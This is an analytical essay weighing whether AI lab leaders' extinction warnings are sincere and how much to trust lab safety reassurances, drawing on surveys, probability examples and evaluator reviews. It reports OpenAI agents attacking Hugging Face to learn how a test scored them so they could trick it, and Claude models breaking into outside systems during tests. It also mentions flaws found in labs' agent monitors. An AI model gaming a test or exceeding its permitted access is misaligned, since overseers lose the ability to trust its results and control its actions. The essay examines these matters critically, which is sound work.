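Amodei's own account, in his November 2026 essay, starts later. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 to advance medicine, soon saw the risks, and was working on them by 2016. If he were inventing a history of early concern, he would probably have claimed the earlier date.

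Amodei wrote the 2016 work, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with five co-authors while he was at Google. It discusses accidents, such as how a cleaning robot could knock over a vase or cover up a mess so that its camera no longer sees it. Amodei and his co-authors set aside the most extreme scenarios because they thought these led to imprecise speculation. The paper shows that Amodei worked on safety before he had a safety-minded company to promote, but it gives little sign that he expected extinction. It also helps his case because one of its five problems was a system that finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, METR found that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test they were taking calculated its scores, so that they could trick it.

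In a 2017 podcast interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei, then an employee of OpenAI, worried that a race between AI developers would push safety aside and asked, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that labs might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Critics who compare Amodei's 2026 plan to a cartel are attacking an idea he held nine years earlier, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no shares to sell. But even then the idea was not against his employer's interest, because OpenAI was well behind DeepMind and a coalition tends to help those who are behind.

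Sam Altman wrote two blog posts called *Machine Intelligence* in early 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the first he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In the second he asked governments to regulate it, and said that ideal rules would slow "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". Altman had no AI company to protect at the time, but his ideal regulation already favoured some developers over others. Within three months he was proposing to start a lab of his own, and OpenAI opened that December.

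Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, discussed the dangers of very intelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, a small discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". When he was asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he said the chance might be 5% or might be 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. DeepMind had no product at the time, and the interview was unlikely to reach potential customers.

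Alexander's claim that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" is therefore too strong. Their early statements were vaguer and sometimes milder, and Legg's best-known one came after he founded DeepMind. But the documents refute the idea that these men invented their fears to sell models they had already built.

Someone who sincerely fears AI still chooses when to say so, to whom, and which remedy to recommend. Altman called for regulation in 2015 and for licensing in 2023, then told the Senate in 2025 that government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have held the same view of the danger throughout. A long-held belief can even be more useful to a company than an invented one, because journalists who check the speaker's history will find that he means it.

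### What they wrote in private

Private warnings are harder to dismiss as advertising than public essays are, provided that the writer didn't expect publication and the reader had nothing to offer in return. A lab leader can't impress customers by writing to a colleague, so one who didn't believe in the danger would gain little by sounding afraid.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit mission, and both sides have since made old emails public. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is consistent with Altman's blog posts. But anyone who wanted Musk's money had a reason to sound worried, because Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear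 weapons in 2014 and had given $10 million in January 2015 for research on making it safe.

An email from January 2016 is better evidence, because its writer already had Musk's support. Musk had circulated a blog post arguing that publishing AI research openly might help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, took the scenario seriously. He replied that the lab should share less as it got closer to building advanced AI, but that for the time being sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Sutskever evidently believed in the danger. He also said privately that OpenAI's openness was partly a way to attract staff, which gives readers some reason to ask what else the lab said in public for that purpose.

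Other private evidence concerns money. In a 2017 diary entry that the lawsuit brought to light, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Hedley told the *New Yorker*, in a passage Alexander quotes, that when he presented his plan for a coalition, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Alexander describes a safety faction under Amodei and a business faction under Brockman, and says the business faction usually prevailed. If he is right, no single motive explains what OpenAI said.

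Sutskever also testified under oath in the case. He said that in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, executives warned that OpenAI might not survive, and the director Helen Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Nobody would say this to raise a share price, but Toner was an outside director with no shares, and Sutskever was recalling a heated meeting two years later. The lawsuit also provides no evidence of what people wrote inside Anthropic, and litigants publicise the documents that help them.

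Jacob Coxon, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, says that lab executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the public warnings understate what the executives believe rather than exaggerate it. His account needs corroboration, and Mowshowitz provides some in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He writes that labs discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mainly through their culture but sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company using fear as marketing would not do this.

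Interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, fit his description. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the project, counts twelve current and former lab employees in the published interviews. Only one had worked at Anthropic, and he had left. But Evan Hubinger posted his own estimate and kept his job, and almost every large company prefers that executives speak for it. A firm trying to exploit alarm might also want to control how its staff expressed it.

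### Whether the plot would make sense

Polling supports Alexander's view that frightening people would be a foolish marketing strategy for the industry. Mowshowitz cites one poll in which 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and another in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping its development.

This is a good argument against a coordinated plan, but a less effective one against the weaker claim that companies have sometimes benefited from raising alarm. One lab can profit while the industry suffers, and investors can reward frightened founders without anybody planning it. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* grants that the field has plenty of true believers, but argues that their fear became the industry's standard view partly because it was convenient for the companies.

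The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, goes further and blames "nominally independent" campaigners outside the labs. He says their insistence on AI's enormous power gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He offers no measure of this effect. But if he is even partly right, companies benefited from their opponents' warnings, and Alexander's argument about bad plots doesn't rule that out. Like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, campaigners and companies can help each other even when they want different things.

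Some critics of the labs accept that the warnings are sincere. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says he thinks many of the views about safety are "very genuinely held". He worries that OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper competitors and would gain from rules against those competitors. Proof that Altman or Amodei is sincere would not address that concern.

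### The survey of 1,580 researchers

One can ask experts who don't sell AI whether the fear is well founded. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers collected in December 2024. Those answers predate the attacks and resignations of 2026, so Coxon's post can't have influenced them.

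For the main question, researchers estimated how likely further progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2% a year earlier. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

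The question behind these figures is broader than readers may realize from a headline. It includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and the main version sets no deadline. Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction within the next decade.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
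| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None reported | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the figures for Irving and Williams, and SMARTmania reports Nanda's. Insiders who give interviews about extinction are not typical of lab staff. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts, and its sample over-represents safety teams, as SMARTmania acknowledges. The numbers show that many outsiders think the danger is too large to ignore, which is enough for most policy purposes, but they don't establish that outsiders are "just as concerned".

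AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, then removed those it had invited by mistake. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share holding that view would be about 34% instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%. Either would still be a large minority of the field. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it worked hard to limit this kind of bias in the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate.

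*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* illustrates how much self-selection can matter. It reports a survey of the audience at a public discussion of AI's dangers at Harvard. Before the discussion, the median answer to a similar question was a probability of around 50%.

Researchers also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety, so Hanania exaggerates when he concludes, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. The answers also depend heavily on wording. According to Portfolio, researchers expected machines to have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, yet gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Since their answers to two such similar questions were 56 years apart, their estimates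 of extinction risk should not be treated as measurements.

Despite concern about catastrophe, most respondents did not favour slowing down either. When asked which pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the Hugging Face attack, but the surveys' different samples and questions could also explain the difference.

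Two other surveys used different questions, and their results appear to conflict. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about what AI is doing now. In the AI Impacts survey, far more researchers were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). In the other survey, 272 specialists in AI risk judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). A catastrophe was defined as more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, so a purely financial disaster would count. People who specialise in AI risk also probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

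The most direct comparison of insiders and outsiders goes against Alexander. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But academics were more sceptical than frontier lab researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth, and the argument in Amodei's September essay depends on it doing so. The groups may disagree because academics haven't seen the labs' unpublished results, or because lab researchers overrate what they see every day, and 25 interviews can't settle which.

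### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the technology behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe, but LeCun does not. Alexander counts Hinton and Bengio as independent because neither "was affiliated with a major AI company", but he also mentions that Hinton left Google in 2023. Hinton had worked there for a decade, after Google bought his start-up.

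Hinton was 75 when he resigned and needed neither another job nor publicity for a product. In 2023 he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He was responding to Hubinger's figure, so his 10% and Hubinger's are not independent estimates.

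Bengio, a professor in Montreal, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". He leads LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 with about $30 million from donors to develop safer AI. Concern about AI helps him raise money for that work, though he was already one of the most cited scientists and could have found easier ways to fund a laboratory. LeCun also has a financial interest in what he says, because his company competes with the labs and investors value it at about $3 billion.

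Other outsiders doubt the argument itself. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody could prove the prediction wrong. Her objection applies to the percentages, and Hinton partly concedes it when he admits that nobody knows how to estimate them. Eric Xing, who studies machine learning at Carnegie Mellon and has founded AI companies, disputes one route to extinction. He says that making a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, so a design from a chatbot would most likely fail.

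### How much agreement is worth

Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes AI lab employees as "deeply convinced of the singular importance of AI", and someone who thinks language models are a fad is unlikely to apply. Agreement within a lab therefore reflects its hiring as well as the evidence about AI. Academics also chose to study AI, so a weaker selection effect applies to them. It may favor people who are less worried, since a student who finds the technology frightening might prefer another subject.

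Success can also shape belief. Prospect suggests that technology leaders see AI as dangerous because it is the product of their own genius. People may be flattered to think that their work will decide humanity's fate, and even more flattered to think that they are among the few who can be trusted with it. Vanity doesn't explain Bengio's warnings well, since he has said he regrets his life's work. It better explains those of a chief executive who concludes that the danger is a reason for his company to stay ahead.

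The people who made the early statements were also connected to one another. Three of the five people at the 2013 MIRI discussion, including Amodei, read drafts of Altman's 2015 blog posts, and Altman thanked Amodei in particular. Altman recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as Musk had the year before. Legg gave his 2011 interview to Yudkowsky's site. Alexander wrote the blog post that Sutskever answered in January 2016. Paul Christiano, whom Alexander lists among those who left a lab to work on the danger, co-wrote the 2016 paper with Amodei and was the other member of Amodei's safety team at OpenAI. Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He no longer works for a lab, but he and Amodei developed their views together.

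Money connects them too. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, was also an early investor in DeepMind and has donated to MIRI and to Bengio's LawZero. AI Impacts, which runs the researcher survey, was once based at MIRI. Leicht expects newly rich lab employees to become major donors to AI safety groups, which would make it even harder to find an outside expert with no financial link to a lab. These links don't mean that Tallinn tells anyone what to think. Donors usually look for people who already agree with them, so an observer who counts those people as separate witnesses will overestimate the evidence.

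A standard statistical formula shows how quickly the value of agreement can shrink. Call the number of experts *n* and the correlation between their errors *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,580 researchers in the survey are worth about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but researchers who attend the same conferences and read the same papers surely share some errors. The large sample makes the survey a better guide to what researchers think, and adds much less to what anyone knows about the danger.

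People can also agree because they have read the same good evidence. Doctors who rely on the same clinical trials aren't independent of each other, but their agreement is still useful if the trials were sound. In AI, this makes agreement more useful for claims about what systems have already done. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, grew out of a non-profit that Christiano founded, so it belongs to the same circle. But its account rests on messages and files that the agents exchanged, and a sceptic with access to them could check it. A forecast of extinction rests much more on judgement, and people who learned to think about the problem together are likely to make the same mistakes.

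Hinton and Bengio are useful witnesses here because an early fear of AI didn't draw them into the field. Both had worked on AI for decades before they began to warn publicly of catastrophe. By 2023 they had certainly heard the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which had circulated for years without persuading most AI researchers. Both had much of their life's work to lose by accepting those arguments.

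## How far to discount reassurances from the same companies

Hinton and Bengio warn mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. A lab could accept all their warnings and still be right to tell its customers that this year's model is safe. Labs say this about nearly every model they sell, so a single reassurance is usually weak evidence.

Suppose a listener thinks a new model is 80% likely to be safe. Suppose also that the lab has a 95% chance of calling the model safe if it is, and an 80% chance of calling it safe if it isn't, because it has missed the problem or wants to sell the model. Out of 100 such models, 80 are safe, and the lab vouches for 76 of them. It also vouches for 16 of the 20 unsafe ones. Since 76 of the 92 reassurances are true, hearing one should raise the listener's confidence only to about 83%.

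The lab says nothing about four of the safe models and four of the unsafe ones, so a model without a reassurance has only a 50% chance of being safe. The probabilities are invented, but when anyone reassures people almost every time, listeners learn little from each reassurance and a good deal when one is missing.

### What silence means

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers should sometimes assume the worst when a seller stays silent. Suppose five labs have measured the chance that their model will contribute to a disaster, and got 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each lab can prove its result but can't fake one. If all five keep quiet, customers assume that each lab's risk is the average, 3%, so the labs with 1% and 2% gain by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 4% for the silent labs, so the lab with 3% gains by publishing, and after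 that the lab with 4% does too. Only the lab with 5% has nothing to gain by publishing, so customers can infer its result from its silence.

This reasoning fails if customers don't know whether a lab has measured anything. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 without mentioning any safety tests, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether it had run some and kept the results private. If developers tested all 100 of our models and published only good results, the absence of a result would prove that a model was unsafe. Suppose instead that they test only 60, with the same proportion of safe models. The models without published results then include 32 safe ones that nobody tested and all 20 unsafe ones, so a model without a published result still has a 62% chance of being safe.

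Publishing can also hurt a company commercially. In November 2026 METR finished a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic would want to hide its training methods from rivals whether or not the methods were dangerous, so readers can't take the omissions as an admission of danger.

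Listeners may also be too trusting. In an experiment that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, and another player guessed it. Players who saw low numbers tended to hide them, and the guessers did not lower their guesses enough after silence.

Labs don't always want to look harmless. A lab trying to impress investors may be glad to publish proof that its model is good at hacking, so if it publishes nothing about hacking, the most likely explanation may be that the model is bad at it.

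### Checking a reassurance

How far an outsider can check a reassurance depends on what the lab is claiming.

| Claim | How an outsider can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: "the model is below the danger threshold" | Test the model, and watch what people do with it after release | Abilities the tests missed, and newer models |
| Control: "our safeguards work" | Attack the safeguards, and inspect the logs for failures | Weaknesses nobody thought to try |
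| Future conduct: "we will pause if necessary" | Compare past promises with what happened, and see who can enforce this one | Almost everything, until keeping the promise becomes expensive |

In February 2026 Anthropic said there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

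Five of the 16 staff surveyed at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the danger in or out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, as did the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of science. METR (2026) added that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The reassurance was also out of date by the time METR published its review in May, because Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier. Neither the reassurance nor the review covered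 that model.

Outsiders are even less able to test models that a lab keeps for itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and was using in its research. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

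METR's estimate doesn't prove the August statement false, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared one period with another and used three more months of data. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A claim that a model is below a threshold can become false within months, and the lab usually knows first.

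A company's assurances about its safeguards can be wrong even when the company believes them. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, it failed to apply them to 133 million conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic did not notice at the time, but it disclosed the fault itself in August and, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, revised its earlier assurance about chemical and biological weapons. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had lied, but it had vouched for the safeguard without checking that it was switched on everywhere.

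Outsiders who attack a lab's safeguards tend to find weaknesses. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new flaws. That October METR reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had done the same at OpenAI with similar results. OpenAI's monitoring had already failed in practice. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th of that month, and according to its technical report, OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

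Anthropic also explained away an incident too quickly. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, the company told Congress that the cause was a faulty test setup and not "misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, writes that the company later retreated from this explanation, in a list of criticisms quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The same article reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. METR criticised the methods behind the estimate but agreed that the risk was low. METR's two kinds of finding are compatible if today's models seldom try to exploit the holes.

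### Promises about future conduct

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release and protect the weights from theft. Nine more had joined by the following summer. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 in 2025 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

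Those zeros partly reflect a lack of disclosure. A company has good reason not to tell thieves how it guards its weights, so some of the 11 may have kept the promise without showing it. A review in *MIT Technology Review* a year after the first companies signed found more attempts to break models before release and more watermarks on AI-generated material, but little progress on transparency or accountability.

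OpenAI made a more precise promise that same July, when it said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. The company disbanded the team the same month, after both of its leaders resigned. OpenAI had never said how much it would provide each year, so for some time it could fall behind without clearly breaking its promise.

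Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment from its safety policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when the pledge helped the company's reputation and required it to give up little.

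Nine months later, without any such pledge, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. So its written promises have been a poor guide to its conduct in both directions. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". That condition depends on what the company's leaders believe, so nobody outside could tell whether it had been met.

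Anthropic did keep one recent promise quickly. In September Amodei committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees were embedded there.

| Reassurance | Kind | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises 20% of its computing power for safety research, 2023 | Conduct | The team reportedly never got close, and OpenAI disbanded it | Broken, if the reporting is right |
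| Sixteen companies make commitments to the White House, 2023–24 | Conduct | They scored a little over half on public evidence | Partly kept |
| Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards fall behind, 2023 | Conduct | It dropped the pledge in 2026 | Withdrawn |
| Anthropic relies on its bioweapon filters, 2025–26 | Control | The filters did not cover contractors for eleven months | Partly false, and disclosed by Anthropic |
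| Anthropic says Opus 4.6 can't automate research, 2026 | Capability | METR agreed, mainly because of other evidence | Held up |
| Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low, August 2026 | Capability and control | METR criticised the method but agreed | Held up |
| Anthropic promises to accept embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Conduct | METR staff arrived within five weeks | Kept, with limits on access |

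The table is not a random sample. It includes more of Anthropic's reassurances because Anthropic has published more that outsiders can check, so Anthropic's longer list of failures doesn't show that it is less reliable than Google or Meta.

### What earns a reassurance more credit

In the example at the start of this section, the lab vouched for 76 safe models and 16 unsafe ones. An outside evaluator helps by catching some of the 16.

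| Arrangement | False reassurances that survive | Chance that a model is safe if the lab's reassurance stands |
|---|---|---|
| The lab checks itself | 16 | 83% |
| An evaluator exposes half of the false ones | 8 | 90% |
| An evaluator exposes nine in ten | 1.6 | 98% |
| An evaluator finds them, but the lab can secretly block publication | 16 | 83% |

The figures assume that the evaluator never wrongly contradicts a true reassurance. The last row shows why the freedom to publish matters as much as access. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its February report, though it didn't. But it had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared, and could have drawn the conclusion that Grossman and Milgrom recommend.

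Reviewers' access has improved over time. METR staff wrote an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, because they did not want people to think someone was officially watching the labs. They explained that their arrangements with the labs were only informal. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. The reviewers still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and they did not think their methods would work against a developer who tried to deceive them.

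Employees also need to be free to talk to evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators' access is less useful.

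A reassurance deserves more credit in a company's prospectus than in an essay or blog post, because a false statement in a prospectus carries greater liability. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But the maximum fine for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A false statement in Anthropic's prospectus could cost it far more, since investors can sue to recover their losses on an $81 billion offering.

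In principle, liability for the harm itself would be the best check on these reassurances, because a company would lose money when its reassurance turned out to be false. Liability works less well as the danger grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to have inside access and to make their findings public. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish their findings without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain material, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of how its models are built. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*,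 METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. These terms are much better than those for METR's November study, when Anthropic could redact anything it wanted.

Amodei compares METR's arrangement with Anthropic to that of government supervisors, who sometimes work inside large banks. Karpf replies that the supervisors are there because the law requires it and that banks obey them because they fear enormous fines. METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

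Karpf is right about METR's powers, but embarrassment is also a penalty, especially for a listed company that markets itself as careful. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, investors and legislators would want to know why. This is a weaker deterrent than a fine and depends on people noticing, but it should make Anthropic's managers more careful about what they claim.

Karpf also worries about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much to apply for them eventually. Evaluators who hope to work for a company have a reason not to offend it. He compares the plan to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The example supports his point about money better than his point about enforcement. American law already required Enron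 to have an outside audit, and Andersen failed anyway. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work.

That history makes Accenture, Anthropic's other evaluator, look like the bigger problem. The American Conservative described the deal as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* instead reported that each company would commit at least $1 billion to building up the work, so the sum is not simply a fee. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation directly and says the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

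On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 researchers, including Hinton, published a letter saying that for an evaluator to be independent, a lab should not own or govern it, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Accenture has trouble meeting the condition about other business, because in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and said it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude.

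### Who pays METR

METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. It uses large amounts of free model access from the labs. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it announced it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival.

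Critics say METR's funding ties it to Anthropic. The American Conservative claims that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave shares in Anthropic to a non-profit, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the writer Kevin Bass's claim that these shares help fund METR through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares did not go to his organisation. Protos had not verified Bass's account.

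METR names neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though its list is incomplete and includes pooled funds whose original donors are hard to identify. It does name the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor. METR's rules bar funding from the labs and their employees but not from people who own shares in them, so both sides can be telling the truth. METR could narrow the disagreement by publishing how much it receives from anyone with a large holding in a lab it evaluates.

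A conflict of interest matters to the extent that it changes what METR reports. METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey and reported weaknesses in the company's monitoring, which one would not expect from an evaluator biased in the company's favor. Its finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled is weaker evidence of independence, because METR published it two weeks before the company's shares began trading and some investors may have liked it.

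METR's donors and staff also tend to worry about AI, which should bias it towards alarm. Its agreement that a risk is very low goes against that bias, so by Calvert's reasoning about advisers it deserves extra weight. A listener who thinks METR is mainly loyal to Anthropic should give that agreement less weight.

### Reassurance from people who sell speed

The same discount applies to people who deny the danger and would lose money if others believed in it. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, opposed slowing down and said that a company that isn't confident in a product's safety should not release it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Suppose someone in his position would say this with probability 0.95 if the industry's current pace were safe and 0.9 if it were not. A listener who starts out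 80% confident that the pace is safe should then be 81% confident.

Huang's argument also has a gap unrelated to his motives. A rule about what to release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the model whose agents carried it out and had not released it.

Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called David Sacks's charge of fear-mongering "a convenient line" for Anthropic's rivals and for people in the White House who wanted faster development. A rival that calls a warning hype is offering a reassurance, and its word alone deserves no more trust than that of the lab that gave the warning.

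### Whether the alarmed side wins by construction

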